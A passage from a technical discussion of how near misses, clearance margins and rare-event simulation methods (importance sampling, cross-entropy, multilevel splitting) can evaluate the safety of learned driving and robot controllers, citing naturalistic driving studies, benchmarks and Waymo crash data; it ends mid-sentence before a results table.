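Guo and colleagues thought it would be very difficult, if not impossible, to test directly whether road crashes and near-crashes have the same causes with the data they had. They instead compared contributing factors, such as drowsiness, distraction and icy roads. Crashes had 2.04 such factors on average and near-crashes had 2.14, and no factor occurred only in crashes. They concluded that there was no evidence that the causal mechanisms differed. However, with only 68 crashes, they could easily have missed a real difference.

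The driver of the study car braked, steered or otherwise reacted in 95% of near-crashes but in only 66% of crashes. When the conflict was with the vehicle ahead, drivers reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. Part of this difference comes from the definition of a near-crash, which requires somebody to make an evasive manoeuvre. The data therefore leave out lucky escapes that nobody noticed.

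Guo and colleagues argue that the difference doesn't matter for their purpose of measuring the danger of conditions such as fatigue. It matters a great deal for a learned controller, because the evaluator largely wants to know whether the controller reacts. If the controller sometimes fails to detect a stationary lorry, data on well-executed emergency stops won't reveal the fault. Defining near misses by clearance helps somewhat because it includes cases in which the controller detected nothing and avoided a collision by luck.

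Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, reached a less favourable conclusion from the same 100-Car data. They used two statistical methods to compare crashes in which the study car struck a vehicle from behind with the corresponding near-crashes, and both methods showed a severe discrepancy. They also judged that these crashes had little relevance for improving traffic safety. The discrepancy may therefore partly reflect the crash sample, but the near-crashes were still not simply milder versions of the crashes.

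### Whether the ratio is stable

Suppose tired and alert drivers cover the same distance. The tired drivers have 10 crashes and 60 near-crashes, and the alert drivers have 5 crashes and 50 near-crashes. Judged by crashes alone, tired driving is twice as dangerous. Adding the near-crashes gives totals of 70 and 55, which makes tired driving appear only about 1.3 times as dangerous. The two ratios would agree if both groups had the same number of near-crashes per crash.

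In the 100-Car data, Guo and colleagues found that the number of near-crashes per crash varied significantly with traffic density, road alignment and road surface, but not with the driver's sex or age group, the lighting or the weather. Adding near-crashes to crashes lowered the estimated risk from every factor they assessed, but made the estimates more precise. They therefore recommend treating the combined estimate as a lower bound. This requires the bias to always be in the same direction, which they observed in one study but did not prove.

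Drivers with more near-crashes also had more crashes. A driver's expected number of crashes was 1.23 times as high with each additional near-crash, although some of this link may exist because people who drove more had more of both.

If the ratio of crashes to near-crashes varies, analysts can try to model it. *Crashes and crash‐surrogate events* predicts the ratio from the circumstances of each event, and its predicted crash frequencies agree reasonably well with the observed ones. The test used only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes, too few to show which circumstances matter.

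Severity may also explain some of the variation. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) compared 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes, which analysts rated for severity, with crashes and normal driving. The study supports using near-crashes to model moderate- and high-severity events, but identifies a need to make them better surrogates for extreme crashes. Those are the crashes that most need a surrogate. The ratings are partly subjective because a near-crash has no impact or injury to measure, and people differ in how severe they think it was (*Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*).

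Safe-D's *behavior based predictive safety analytics pilot study* examined 2,458 drivers from SHRP 2. Their scores for sensation seeking and for traffic violations correlated at about 0.2 with near-crashes but only at 0.02 to 0.1 with crashes. Near-crashes may depend more on personality than crashes do. But chance alone could produce the same pattern, because a driver's crash count over a year or two is mostly luck, which weakens its correlation with any other measure.

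The largest recent test, *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), compared hard braking, detected through Google's Android Auto, with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many segments as crashes did. In both states, segments with more hard braking had more crashes, after adjustment for road type, number of lanes, ramps and other features. One freeway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area had more than 80 crashes in ten years and a hard-braking rate over 70 times the average for California freeways.

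The link between hard braking and crashes was about ten times as strong in Virginia as in California, with coefficients on the logarithm of the braking rate of 0.23 and 0.02. If the logarithm is natural, a doubling of hard braking goes with 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. Hard braking helps to find dangerous roads in both states, but a relationship calibrated in one would give very inaccurate crash rates for the other.

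The braking data came from recent months and the crash data from earlier years, so *From Lagging to Leading* shows only that some places have more of both, as one would expect at a badly designed merge. It doesn't show whether crashes fall when hard braking falls, which a developer would want to know after retraining a controller.

### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events more extreme than those on record, such as a flood higher than any measured, can estimate a crash rate without a known ratio of crashes to near misses. It estimates how often contact will occur from the way near misses become rarer as they get closer to contact. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies the theory to time to collision (TTC) without needing crash records.

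In the "peaks over threshold" version, the analyst keeps only the episodes that pass a threshold and measures how far each one goes past it. This distance is the excess. If the threshold is extreme enough, the excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto law, under which the probability that an excess is larger than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ describes how large the excesses typically are, and the shape ξ describes how quickly large ones become rare. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A positive ξ makes extreme excesses more common than in this case, and a negative ξ limits their size.

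Suppose that 1 trip in 1,000 comes within 0.5 metres of another road user, and that σ is 0.1 metres. A trip that comes within 0.3 metres has an excess of 0.2. A crash requires an excess of at least 0.5. With a shape of zero, the probability of that is e^(−5), or about 0.0067, and multiplying by 1 in 1,000 gives about 7 crashes per million trips. Other shapes give very different answers:

| Shape ξ | Near misses within 0.3 m, out of 100 | Estimated crashes per million trips |
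|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 8 | 0 |
| 0 | 14 | 7 |
| +0.2 | 19 | 31 |

With a shape of −0.2, the largest possible excess is σ/0.2, or 0.5 metres, so the model gives crashes a probability of zero. With a shape of +0.2, the probability of reaching contact is 2^(−5), or 1 in 32. Yet the near misses would look much the same in both cases. An analyst with 100 near misses would have to distinguish a count of 8 very close ones from a count of 14 or 19, although chance alone typically changes such counts by three or four.

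One hundred near misses correspond to 100,000 trips. If the fitted shape is near zero, the usual large-sample formulas give a 95% upper bound of about 30 crashes per million trips. The rule of three gives the same bound using only the fact that 100,000 trips passed without a crash. With a million trips, the extrapolated bound falls to about 11 per million, but the fleet would have about seven real crashes on average over that many trips. In this example, extrapolation gives the developer an estimate that counting crashes can't provide, but a small dataset still isn't enough to prove that the controller is safe.

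The threshold is also hard to set. If it is too loose, ordinary driving enters the sample and the Pareto law no longer fits, and if it is too strict, too few episodes remain to fit the law. Liu (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation*, warns that arbitrary thresholds bias the crash estimate, and instead estimates the threshold together with the rest of the model. Liu tested five versions on conflicts from three junctions in Surrey, British Columbia, and the one that combined a lognormal law for ordinary conflicts with a Pareto law for extreme ones estimated crashes best. Measurement error can also distort the fit. If the sensors misjudge clearance by 10 centimetres, the error is as large as σ in the example.

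If the common-cause premise is false, more data won't correct the estimate. Suppose the shape parameter in the example is zero, but the controller also fails to detect a white lorry once in 100,000 trips and drives straight into it. These crashes add 10 per million trips to the 7 that the model predicts. The model misses them because it extrapolates only to more extreme versions of the recorded near misses, and a car that drives into a lorry at full speed doesn't have a series of narrower and narrower escapes first.

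### The Fisher-information argument

*Simulating the Unseen* makes a mathematical case for learning from near misses. The paper puts the average probability of a crash in one time step of driving, p, between one in a billion and one in a million. If each step records only whether a crash occurred, it provides about 1/p of Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. The Cramér–Rao bound then implies that an unbiased estimate of p from N independent steps has a relative error of at least about 1/√(Np). Since Np is the expected number of crashes, an error of 10% requires about 100 crashes, however many uneventful steps there are.

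The proposed remedy is to count near misses as well. A model calculates the probability of a crash from the preceding seconds of driving, and a step without a crash counts as a near miss if that probability exceeds a threshold τ. For N steps, with crash rate p and near-miss rate α per step, the relative error falls to about 1/√(N(p + α)). With a million steps, p at one in a million and α at 99 in a million, the error drops from 100% to 10%.

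But the 10% error applies to p + α, the combined rate of crashes and near misses, and the developer wanted p, the crash rate. Calculating p from p + α requires knowing what share of dangerous situations ends in a crash, which the formula doesn't provide.

The gain depends on knowing how likely a risky step is to end in a crash, as a simpler case shows. Suppose 1% of time steps are risky, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash, and the rest are perfectly safe. Then p is again one in a million. A million steps will include about one crash, which is almost useless for estimating p, but about 10,000 risky steps, enough to estimate their share to within about 1%. Multiplying that share by 1 in 10,000 gives p just as precisely, if 1 in 10,000 is correct. If the true chance is 3 in 10,000, the estimate is too low by a factor of three but appears just as precise. Checking the chance to within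 10% by observation would take about 100 crashes, the same number as before.

The gain from using near misses to estimate crash risk depends on a correct model of crash probability. Developers could take that model from physics, simulation or another fleet with more crashes, and near misses would then save them a great deal of driving. But they would have to trust a figure from elsewhere, and the tenfold difference between Virginia and California is a reason for caution. Developers who only want to find the most dangerous episodes can use a less accurate model, because one whose probabilities are all three times too low still ranks the episodes correctly.

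*Simulating the Unseen* reports no consensus on what a time to collision (TTC) between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds implies about the risk of a collision, because many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely. According to the paper, such measures are reliable for ranking severity but not for estimating absolute risk, except when their values are close to zero. The paper also criticizes extreme value theory for relying on strong, hard-to-verify assumptions about the shape of the tail.

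### Other people's errors and the controller's recoveries

A near miss is a dangerous situation that the controller escapes. Suppose controller A gets into 100 dangerous situations per million kilometres and escapes 99 of them, which gives it 99 near misses and 1 crash. Controller B gets into 50 over the same distance and escapes 45, which gives it 45 near misses and 5 crashes. Choosing the controller with the fewest near misses would mean choosing B, which crashes five times as often as A.

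Improving a controller can raise its near-miss count. If a new version brakes earlier for pedestrians, some situations that would have been crashes become near misses. An update that slows the controller's reactions may lower the count because more dangerous situations end in crashes. Counting crashes and near misses together avoids favoring the slower version, but the total measures only how often dangerous situations occur.

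Other people's mistakes often cause near misses, so a controller in a city where drivers frequently cut in will have more of them than an identical one in a quiet suburb. Guo and colleagues count a near-crash regardless of who caused it or who avoided the collision. Recording who did each helps to separate the controller's own errors from cases where it avoided a collision that someone else nearly caused.

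However, removing every near miss that another driver started would discard evidence about how safe the controller is. When a car cuts in, a controller that keeps a long gap may not have to brake hard, while one that follows closely will. Comparing controllers on the same roads, or on the same set of dangerous situations, preserves this difference in safety and removes most of the effect of traffic.

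Every car that runs the same learned controller has the same faults, so a company can pool near-miss evidence from its whole fleet. This is an advantage over the drivers and miners in these studies, since one driver's near-crash is weak evidence of how other drivers will behave. The company could directly test whether near misses predict crashes by checking whether versions of the controller with fewer near misses later had fewer crashes per kilometre.

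Outsiders can rarely check whether near misses predict failures. Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve employees of autonomous-vehicle companies who work with crash and near-crash records for *My Precious Crash Data* (2025). The employees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and the companies rarely share such records beyond what the law requires. The required reports often give little more than the month, the manufacturer and whether anyone was injured.

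## What near-miss data shows that success rates hide

The margins used to identify near misses can distinguish controllers with identical success rates, even if developers can't use near misses to estimate how often a controller will crash. Suppose two warehouse robots each complete all 300 simulated runs. The first robot's minimum clearance averages 2.0 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The second robot's averages 0.75 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres.

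If minimum clearance follows a normal distribution and values below zero mean contact, the first robot would practically never hit anything, because its average is 6.7 standard deviations above zero. The second robot's average is only three standard deviations above zero, so it would hit something in about 0.13% of runs, or once in 740. It would still have a 67% chance of completing 300 runs without contact (0.99865³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67).

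Developers who record only passes and failures would need about 2,200 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the second robot fail at least once. Ten runs of each robot are enough to show that one keeps much further from obstacles than the other if developers record clearances.

### How much depends on the tail

The figure of 0.13% comes from the normal curve and not from the runs. In 300 runs, the second robot would come within 25 centimetres of something about seven times, and within 5 centimetres less than once on average. The data therefore contain almost no information about the part of the curve that matters. Other curves with the same average and standard deviation give very different answers:

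| Shape of the second robot's clearances | Failure rate | Chance of 300 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0.32 to 1.18 m | 0% | 100% |
| Normal | 0.13% | 67% |
| Student's t with five degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails | 0.59% | 17% |

Cantelli's inequality limits the failure rate whatever the shape of the distribution. With these averages and standard deviations, the rate can't exceed 2.2% for the first robot or 10% for the second. Both limits are weaker than the 1% that follows from 300 clean runs alone, so without an assumption about the tail, the average and standard deviation don't tighten the limit from the pass count. Extreme value theory gives a better-founded curve than the normal one, but it still requires extrapolation.

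Even the ranking of the two robots could be wrong. If the first robot fails to detect a glass door in one of every 500 runs, its failure rate is 0.2%, higher than the second robot's 0.13%. It would still have a 55% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, and its recorded clearances would look excellent. The clearances are good evidence that the second robot routinely operates with little room for error, but weaker evidence about which robot will crash more.

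### Near misses that people count as successes

A pass label also affects what people do next. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants to judge the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or succeeded only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much closer to the successful one than to the one whose mission failed. This is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew when making it.

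In another of their experiments, participants decided whether a Mars rover should drive on through a dust storm. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged chose to drive on more often, and saw less risk in it, than those without that information. A development team may similarly take the second robot's record of "300 out of 300" as a reason to raise its speed.

The wording of a report can counteract this. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people became more willing to take a risk when a near miss was described as a disaster that did not happen, and more cautious when the description made clear how close the disaster came to happening. The participants responded to short written cases, so the size of the effect on an engineering team is uncertain. But a team can't see how close a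 run came to disaster if nobody recorded the margin.

### What to report beside the success rate

Low quantiles of the margin describe the dangerous end directly, which an average doesn't. The 5% quantile is the clearance that the closest 5% of runs fall below, which for 300 runs means the closest 15. The average clearance of those 15 runs is also useful, because the quantile stays the same whether they came within 30 centimetres of an obstacle or within 3. Under the normal model, a report on the two robots would read:

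| | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without contact | 300 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| Average minimum clearance | 2.0 m | 0.75 m |
| 5% quantile | 1.51 m | 0.34 m |
| Average of the closest 5% | 1.38 m | 0.23 m |
| Runs closer than 0.5 m | 0 | about 48 |

The second robot's 5% quantile has a standard error of about 3 centimetres, so 300 runs measure it well. The standard error rises to 5 centimetres for the 1% quantile, which depends on about three runs.

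*Breakdowns by condition* can change the estimated risk as well as show where it lies. Suppose the second robot's clearances average 0.95 metres by day and 0.55 metres at night, each with a standard deviation of 0.15, and half the runs take place at night. The overall average and standard deviation are still 0.75 and 0.25. But fitting separate normal curves to day and night gives an estimated failure rate of about 0.006%, a twentieth of the earlier figure, and nearly all of that risk is at night. Runs from before and after a software update also need separate analysis, since pooled figures describe neither version.

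When a machine has to work close to obstacles, comparing its clearance with an expert's helps to interpret it. *AirPlayground* (2026), a benchmark for drone navigation, defines clearance as the distance from the drone's centre to an obstacle's surface, minus the radius of the drone's body. It compares the smallest clearance on the controller's predicted path with the clearance an expert kept from the same obstacle. A clearance of 20 centimetres is a warning if the expert left a metre, but unremarkable if the expert also left 20 centimetres. The comparison covers only 0.2 seconds of flight, so it can't reveal a danger that arises a second later.

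A report should also include who created the danger and how the controller responded. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes two simulated collisions of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. In one, another car turned left across its path, and avoiding a crash required braking at more than 4.3 metres per second squared. The system started braking within a second but never braked harder than 3. In the other, a pedestrian was 14.7 metres away when the test began, which left plenty of room, but the system braked late and reached only 2.5. Faster detection would do little for the first case, which needed harder braking. Records of reaction time and braking can also show whether a controller avoided a collision through skill or luck.

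### Margins in driving tests

These two collisions come from a simulated "driver licensing test" that the Michigan team built from 14 scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing the road. Each scenario has 33 to 84 cases of varying difficulty, and the team ran each case three times. Autoware failed a scenario if it had a collision in any run, and it passed 6 of the 14.

For five of the passed scenarios, Liu and colleagues also report how close the car came to the other road user. Autoware passed all 40 cases of following another car and all 40 of merging into a roundabout. When following, its smallest time to collision (TTC) averaged 3.6 seconds and its smallest distance averaged 5.5 metres. When merging, the averages were 1.9 seconds and 2.1 metres. It took 1.02 seconds to react in the roundabout, longer than three-quarters of human drivers took.

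The paper concludes that the system generally keeps safe following distances, but averages can't establish that. An average of 1.9 seconds could come from half the cases at 3 seconds and half at 0.8. The paper also gives no margins for the eight failed scenarios, although Autoware avoided a collision in 32 of the 46 cut-in cases. A developer trying to fix the other 14 would want to know how close those 32 came to a collision.

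Some driving benchmarks put TTC into the score itself. In *NAVSIM*, which Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues published in 2024, a planned path scores zero if the car leaves the drivable area or causes a collision with another road user. Otherwise, the score is

(5 × progress + 5 × TTC + 2 × comfort) / 12,

where each term lies between 0 and 1. The TTC term is 1 if TTC stays above a threshold throughout a four-second simulation and 0 if it doesn't. A car that makes full progress, drives smoothly and narrowly avoids a crash therefore scores 7/12, or 0.58. So does a car that stands still when it could safely have moved, because it loses the five points for progress instead. The total ranks a reckless plan and a timid one equally, and only the separate subscores distinguish them. The threshold also discards most of the margin, since a TTC just above it earns as much as an empty road.

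### A stunt controller outside its training conditions

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, November 2026) shows how much a success rate can depend on the test conditions and on the definition of success. The researchers tested a controller for the J-turn, in which a car drives backwards, spins through 180 degrees and continues forwards in the same direction of travel. The manoeuvre might one day help a car avoid a crash that braking can't prevent. The controller's reported success rate was 90.11%, but its developers had evaluated it only on dry asphalt and from one starting condition.

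The new study ran 1,152 simulated trials, covering every combination of four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the start, twelve settings for when the controller switches between phases, and two factors that shouldn't matter, such as the time of day. The car turned through 180 degrees, give or take 10, in 215 trials (18.7%). For a trial to be accepted, the car also had to have nearly stopped rotating and sliding during the last half-second. Twenty of the 215 failed this test, leaving 195 accepted trials (16.9% of the total).

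Those 20 trials are the closest the study has to near misses, because the car faced the right way but wasn't yet under control. They account for very little of the fall from 90% to 17%, which came almost entirely from the changed conditions. There were no obstacles, so there were no clearances to measure.

The breakdown by condition is far more informative than the overall rate of 16.9%, which does not estimate how often the controller would succeed on a road. Six of the twelve switching settings never produced an accepted trial. Neither did the shortest waiting time, half a second, probably because the simulated car was still settling on its suspension. With the best setting, 56.2% of trials passed, or 75% excluding the half-second starts.

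The simulator's built-in score was misleading in another way. It allowed an error of 25 degrees and included movement after the controller had handed back control. The setting with the best score had a 54.2% success rate, although none of its trials completed the turn during the manoeuvre. The cars typically stopped turning at 158 degrees and coasted round the rest of the way.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues then made two J-turns with a real car, which turned through 179.3 and 170.7 degrees. Both count as successes, but the second was only 0.7 degrees inside the limit. They also found that the simulator's sideways accelerations reached about 4.9 times gravity, which no tyre can produce on asphalt, but the angle the car turned through matched reality well. The simulator's margins in degrees were therefore meaningful, but margins in sideways force would not have been.

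### Robot arms that succeed badly

In manipulation, a robot may complete its task and still do something dangerous on the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tracks each safety rule that applies to a task with a robustness score, divided by the size of the rule's threshold to make forces and distances comparable. In one successful run, the contact force exceeded its limit for a single control step. In another, the robot displaced an unrelated object, which stayed displaced until the end. A final pass label shows neither event, and the finished scene would not show the first. Strictly, these runs are counterexamples to the safety rules rather than near misses, because the robot broke the rules.

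In *RoboEval*, Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025) tested six controllers on eight simulated tasks for two-armed robots. The controller with the highest success rate on a task led in only 34 of 104 comparisons on other measures, such as collisions, path length and smoothness. On a task that involved stacking two blocks, one controller succeeded 4% of the time and another 6%. The first controller's arms hit each other or themselves an average of 23.6 times per episode, compared with 2.0 times for the second.

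Some of these extra measures are easy to misread. One controller moved more smoothly than the human operators on every task, although it was much slower and failed far more often. Wang and colleagues attribute the smoothness to how the network generates actions, not to better control, since people make small corrections that look jerky. The figures also include failed episodes, in which an arm that barely moves can have a short, smooth path. A lead on 34 of 104 measures is therefore less damning than it may seem.

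*Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati et al., 2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing successful runs with each other. The method uses 30 scripted demonstrations of a task to learn which relations between objects stay nearly constant at each stage, such as the alignment of a peg with its hole. It then lowers a run's score when these relations deviate more than they did in the demonstrations. Fifteen people rated 81 successful runs, and the score had a rank correlation of 0.61 with their average rating, compared with 0.42 for path length and 0.33 for smoothness.

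In the peg-insertion task, people rated shorter and smoother runs worse and preferred runs that lined the peg up precisely. The choice of measure also changed which of three controllers came out best, because the method gave its lowest rank to the controller with the shortest and smoothest movements. Agreement with human ratings doesn't show that low-scoring runs are closer to failure. Genua and colleagues measured quality, and someone would still have to check whether low-scoring controllers fail more often when conditions change.

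### When a fleet has enough crashes to count

Developers with a large enough fleet can measure crash rates directly, which removes much of the need for a substitute. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same cities. From 2021 to 2024, the taxis drove about 50 million miles without a human driver and had 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Their rate was 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

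This crash data gives much stronger evidence about crashes than any collection of near misses could, because using it requires no assumption about how often near misses turn into collisions. Crash reports can also show who caused the danger. The researchers judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes.

Teoh and colleagues had to read hundreds of incident descriptions and judge which ones a reasonable person would have reported. Their result applies to one company in particular places, and the reduction was much smaller in San Francisco (35%) than in Phoenix (76%). They also point out that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a system safe, since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

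Fifty million miles are still too few to assess the rarest outcomes. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study, but the human rate in the same data would produce only about 1.1 on average over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes either.

Crash counts are also slow to reveal a change. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, a new software version would have about six crashes in its first five million miles, and chance would often move that number by two or three. A version that crashed 30% more often could easily go unnoticed. Close calls accumulate faster and can give an earlier warning, provided the update hasn't changed the share of them that end in a crash.

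Breaking crashes down by type shows where data on margins could be useful. On its own safety page, Waymo reports 10 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 262 expected from its human benchmark. For rear-end crashes, it reports 57 compared with 102, a much smaller improvement. Other drivers may be following too closely, or the taxis may be braking harder than people expect. Records of braking and following distance could help distinguish between these explanations.

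Few other developers can use this approach. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies don't, so their crash rates can't be calculated. A company with twenty delivery robots may go years without a crash to count.

### Margins as targets

A margin can stop being informative once developers are rewarded for improving it (Goodhart's law). If a benchmark counts passes closer than 0.5 metres, a controller can get a perfect score by passing everyone at 0.51 metres. If it scores time to collision with the vehicle ahead, a car can do well by braking hard at the slightest sign of a hazard, which raises the risk of being hit from behind.

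Picking the version with the best result can unintentionally inflate the measured margin. Suppose developers test 20 equally good versions of the second warehouse robot in 300 independent runs each. The highest measured 5% quantile will exceed the true value by about 6 centimetres on average. Testing the chosen version again on new scenarios removes this error.

A score can also mislead when it measures what the controller was trained to optimise. The stunt controller was trained to minimise the error in the car's final heading, and the misleading built-in score also depended on that heading. Chandra Shekar and colleagues therefore recommend acceptance criteria that aren't part of the training objective. So if developers penalise small clearances during training, evaluators should rely more on measures such as required braking, along with actual collisions. These measures are never fully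 independent of the training objective, because a controller that learns to keep its distance will usually need less braking too.

The easiest way for a controller to improve almost any margin is to drive more cautiously, or not drive at all. During the Michigan tests, Autoware stopped at a green light because it predicted that a car on the crossing road would run its red light. The stop was unnecessary and blocked the traffic behind, but a measure of distance or TTC to the crossing car would count it as safe. Liu and colleagues estimated a crash rate of about 3 per 1,000 miles in simulated city traffic, roughly a thousand times the human rate, but they excluded runs in which the car got stuck.

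A controller can avoid near misses by freezing, so evaluators can end an episode when the machine stops making progress. *FLUX* (2026), a study of robots that navigate among people, ends a run if the robot moves less than 10 centimetres in over two seconds, or if the run lasts more than two minutes. It reports both the success rate and the smallest distance to a person, so a robot can't do well on both by freezing. But the two-second limit also penalises a robot that stops to let somebody pass.

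## Estimating rare failure probabilities through near-failures

Developers can estimate how often a controller will crash by running it in a simulator, even if it has never crashed on the road. The simplest method, naive Monte Carlo, draws traffic and weather at random, as they occur in reality, and counts the failures. This is very slow when failures are rare. Faster methods use near misses to guide the simulation towards failures, then correct the estimate for having made failures more frequent.

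### Why plain simulation is slow

If a run fails with probability p, the share of failures in n independent runs has a typical relative error of

√((1 − p)/(np)).

As in the Fisher-information argument, estimating the failure probability p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. If p is one in a million, that means 100 million runs. At a minute per run, they would take 190 years on one processor and still take ten weeks on a thousand.

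A minute per simulator run is realistic for controllers that use camera images. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) tested two racing controllers in a simulator that took up to a minute per run. They made 2 million plain runs of each controller to get a reference failure rate. The better controller failed about once in 100,000 runs, so its 2 million runs produced only about 19 failures, and the estimated failure rate had an error of about 23%.

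### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than on the road, and weights each run to compensate. Let r(x) be the probability of conditions x in real traffic, where x might include the weather and the other drivers' behaviour. Let q(x) be their probability in the altered simulator, called the proposal. The weight of a run is the likelihood ratio r(x)/q(x). The estimate of p is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

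Suppose the car ahead brakes hard on 1% of real trips. The controller crashes on one in 1,000 of those trips and on no others, so p is 1 in 100,000. The developers make the car ahead brake hard in half of the simulated runs. Each of those runs gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the others get 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Among 100,000 runs, about 50 end in a crash, and the estimate is 50 × 0.02/100,000, which equals p. Its relative error is about 14%. Plain simulation would need 5 million runs to reach the same error.

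The estimate is correct on average for any proposal that can produce every kind of failure. The best proposal contains only failures, in their real proportions. Every run then has a weight of exactly p, so a single run gives the answer. Developers can't build this proposal without already knowing p and where the failures are, but they can try to approximate it.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method approaches the ideal proposal in rounds. The first round uses ordinary traffic, and few if any of its runs fail, so the algorithm selects the runs with the smallest margins, typically the closest 1% to 20%, and adjusts the proposal to make similar runs common. It weights each selected run by its likelihood ratio so that conditions more likely on the road count for more. The next round draws from the adjusted proposal, and its smallest margins are smaller than those of the previous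 round.

As an example, take a drone that hovers beside a wall and touches it if a gust is more than 4.75 standard deviations above average. If gusts follow a normal distribution, this happens in one run in a million. The algorithm keeps the spread of the gusts fixed and, after each round, moves their average to the weighted average of the strongest tenth. In standard deviations, the ideal course of the search is:

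| Round | Average gust in the simulator | The strongest tenth exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 3.04 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 6.08 |

In the fourth round about half of the runs fail, so the algorithm uses all the failures and moves the average for the last time, to 4.95. About 540 runs from this proposal give a relative error of 10%, compared with the 100 million that plain simulation needs. The four search rounds add only 4,000 runs.

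Describing a traffic scene takes hundreds of numbers instead of one, which makes the search much harder. O'Kelly and colleagues used the method in 2018 on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of Californian motorway with six cars. About 500 numbers specified each run, including 404 parameters of the network that drove the other cars. They counted a run as dangerous if time to collision (TTC) fell below a threshold such as 0.14 seconds, whether or not the cars touched. In runs drawn from the final proposal, other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster. These runs were dangerous 2 to 20 times as often as runs in plain simulation.

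The gain looks smaller when the search runs are included. For a controller that relied on lidar, a laser scanner, O'Kelly and colleagues used 100 search rounds of 5,000 runs. They then used another 100,000 runs to estimate the probability of a time to collision below 0.14 seconds at 2 in 100,000, with a standard error of 45%. Plain simulation with all 600,000 runs would have given an error of about 37%. The search is worthwhile for rarer events, or if developers can reuse its settings. For a second controller, which relied on cameras, 20,000 search runs were enough.

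### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting uses near misses as stepping stones, without any formula for the proposal:

1. Run the controller N times in ordinary traffic and rank the runs by their smallest margin.
2. Keep the closest tenth. The largest margin among them is the first level.
3. Copy the surviving runs until there are N again, and change each copy slightly, for instance by moving another car half a metre. Undo any change that takes the run back above the level, and accept the rest at a rate that keeps conditions as likely as they are in real traffic.
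4. Repeat the second and third steps until the level reaches failure.

The failure probability is the product of the shares that reach each level from the one before. Suppose that one drive in ten comes within 3 metres of another road user, one in ten of those comes within 1.5 metres, and the same share applies at 80, 40 and 15 centimetres and at contact. With six levels, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, but each step only requires estimating a probability of one in ten.

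With 1,000 independent runs per level, each share has a squared relative error of 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. The squared relative error of the product is approximately the sum of these, or 0.054 for six levels. Taking the square root gives a relative error of about 23% from 6,000 runs. Plain simulation would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision. If failures become ten times rarer, splitting needs one more level, while plain simulation needs ten times as many runs.

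In practice, splitting needs more runs than this because a copy resembles its original until the algorithm has changed it several times, and each change takes another run. If ten changes are enough, the five later levels take 10,000 runs each and the total rises to 51,000, which is still about 360 times fewer than plain simulation needs.

In 2019, Norden and colleagues used splitting to test OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, on a simulated motorway with five other cars and random weather. They counted a run as a failure if time to collision (TTC) fell below 0.1 seconds. This happened about once in 10,000 ten-second runs, or once in 1,250 miles. The figure includes near misses as well as crashes, and it applies to a simulated car without the radar that most OpenPilot cars had.

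At this level of rarity, splitting had as little as a tenth of the variance of plain simulation with the same number of runs. For events more common than one in 1,000, plain simulation was better. Norden and colleagues then trained a network on the runs that splitting found and used it as a proposal for importance sampling. This reduced the variance about a hundredfold, even after counting the splitting runs.

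The runs that splitting collects can also help engineers find the causes of failures. In one OpenPilot crash, direct sunlight blinded the camera. The vision network's output correctly indicated that the position of the car ahead was very uncertain, but the planning software did not sufficiently account for this and accelerated into the car. Testing either part alone would not have revealed the fault.

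### Splitting runs partway through

If chance also acts during a run, the algorithm can keep the beginning of a run and simulate only the rest again. Innes and Ramamoorthy did this for a four-second lane change in which the only randomness was error in detecting other vehicles. Their algorithm copies a run up to the moment when the running robustness score of a traffic rule falls below the current level, and continues from there with new detection errors. The average estimates over five repetitions, compared with 100,000 plain runs, were:

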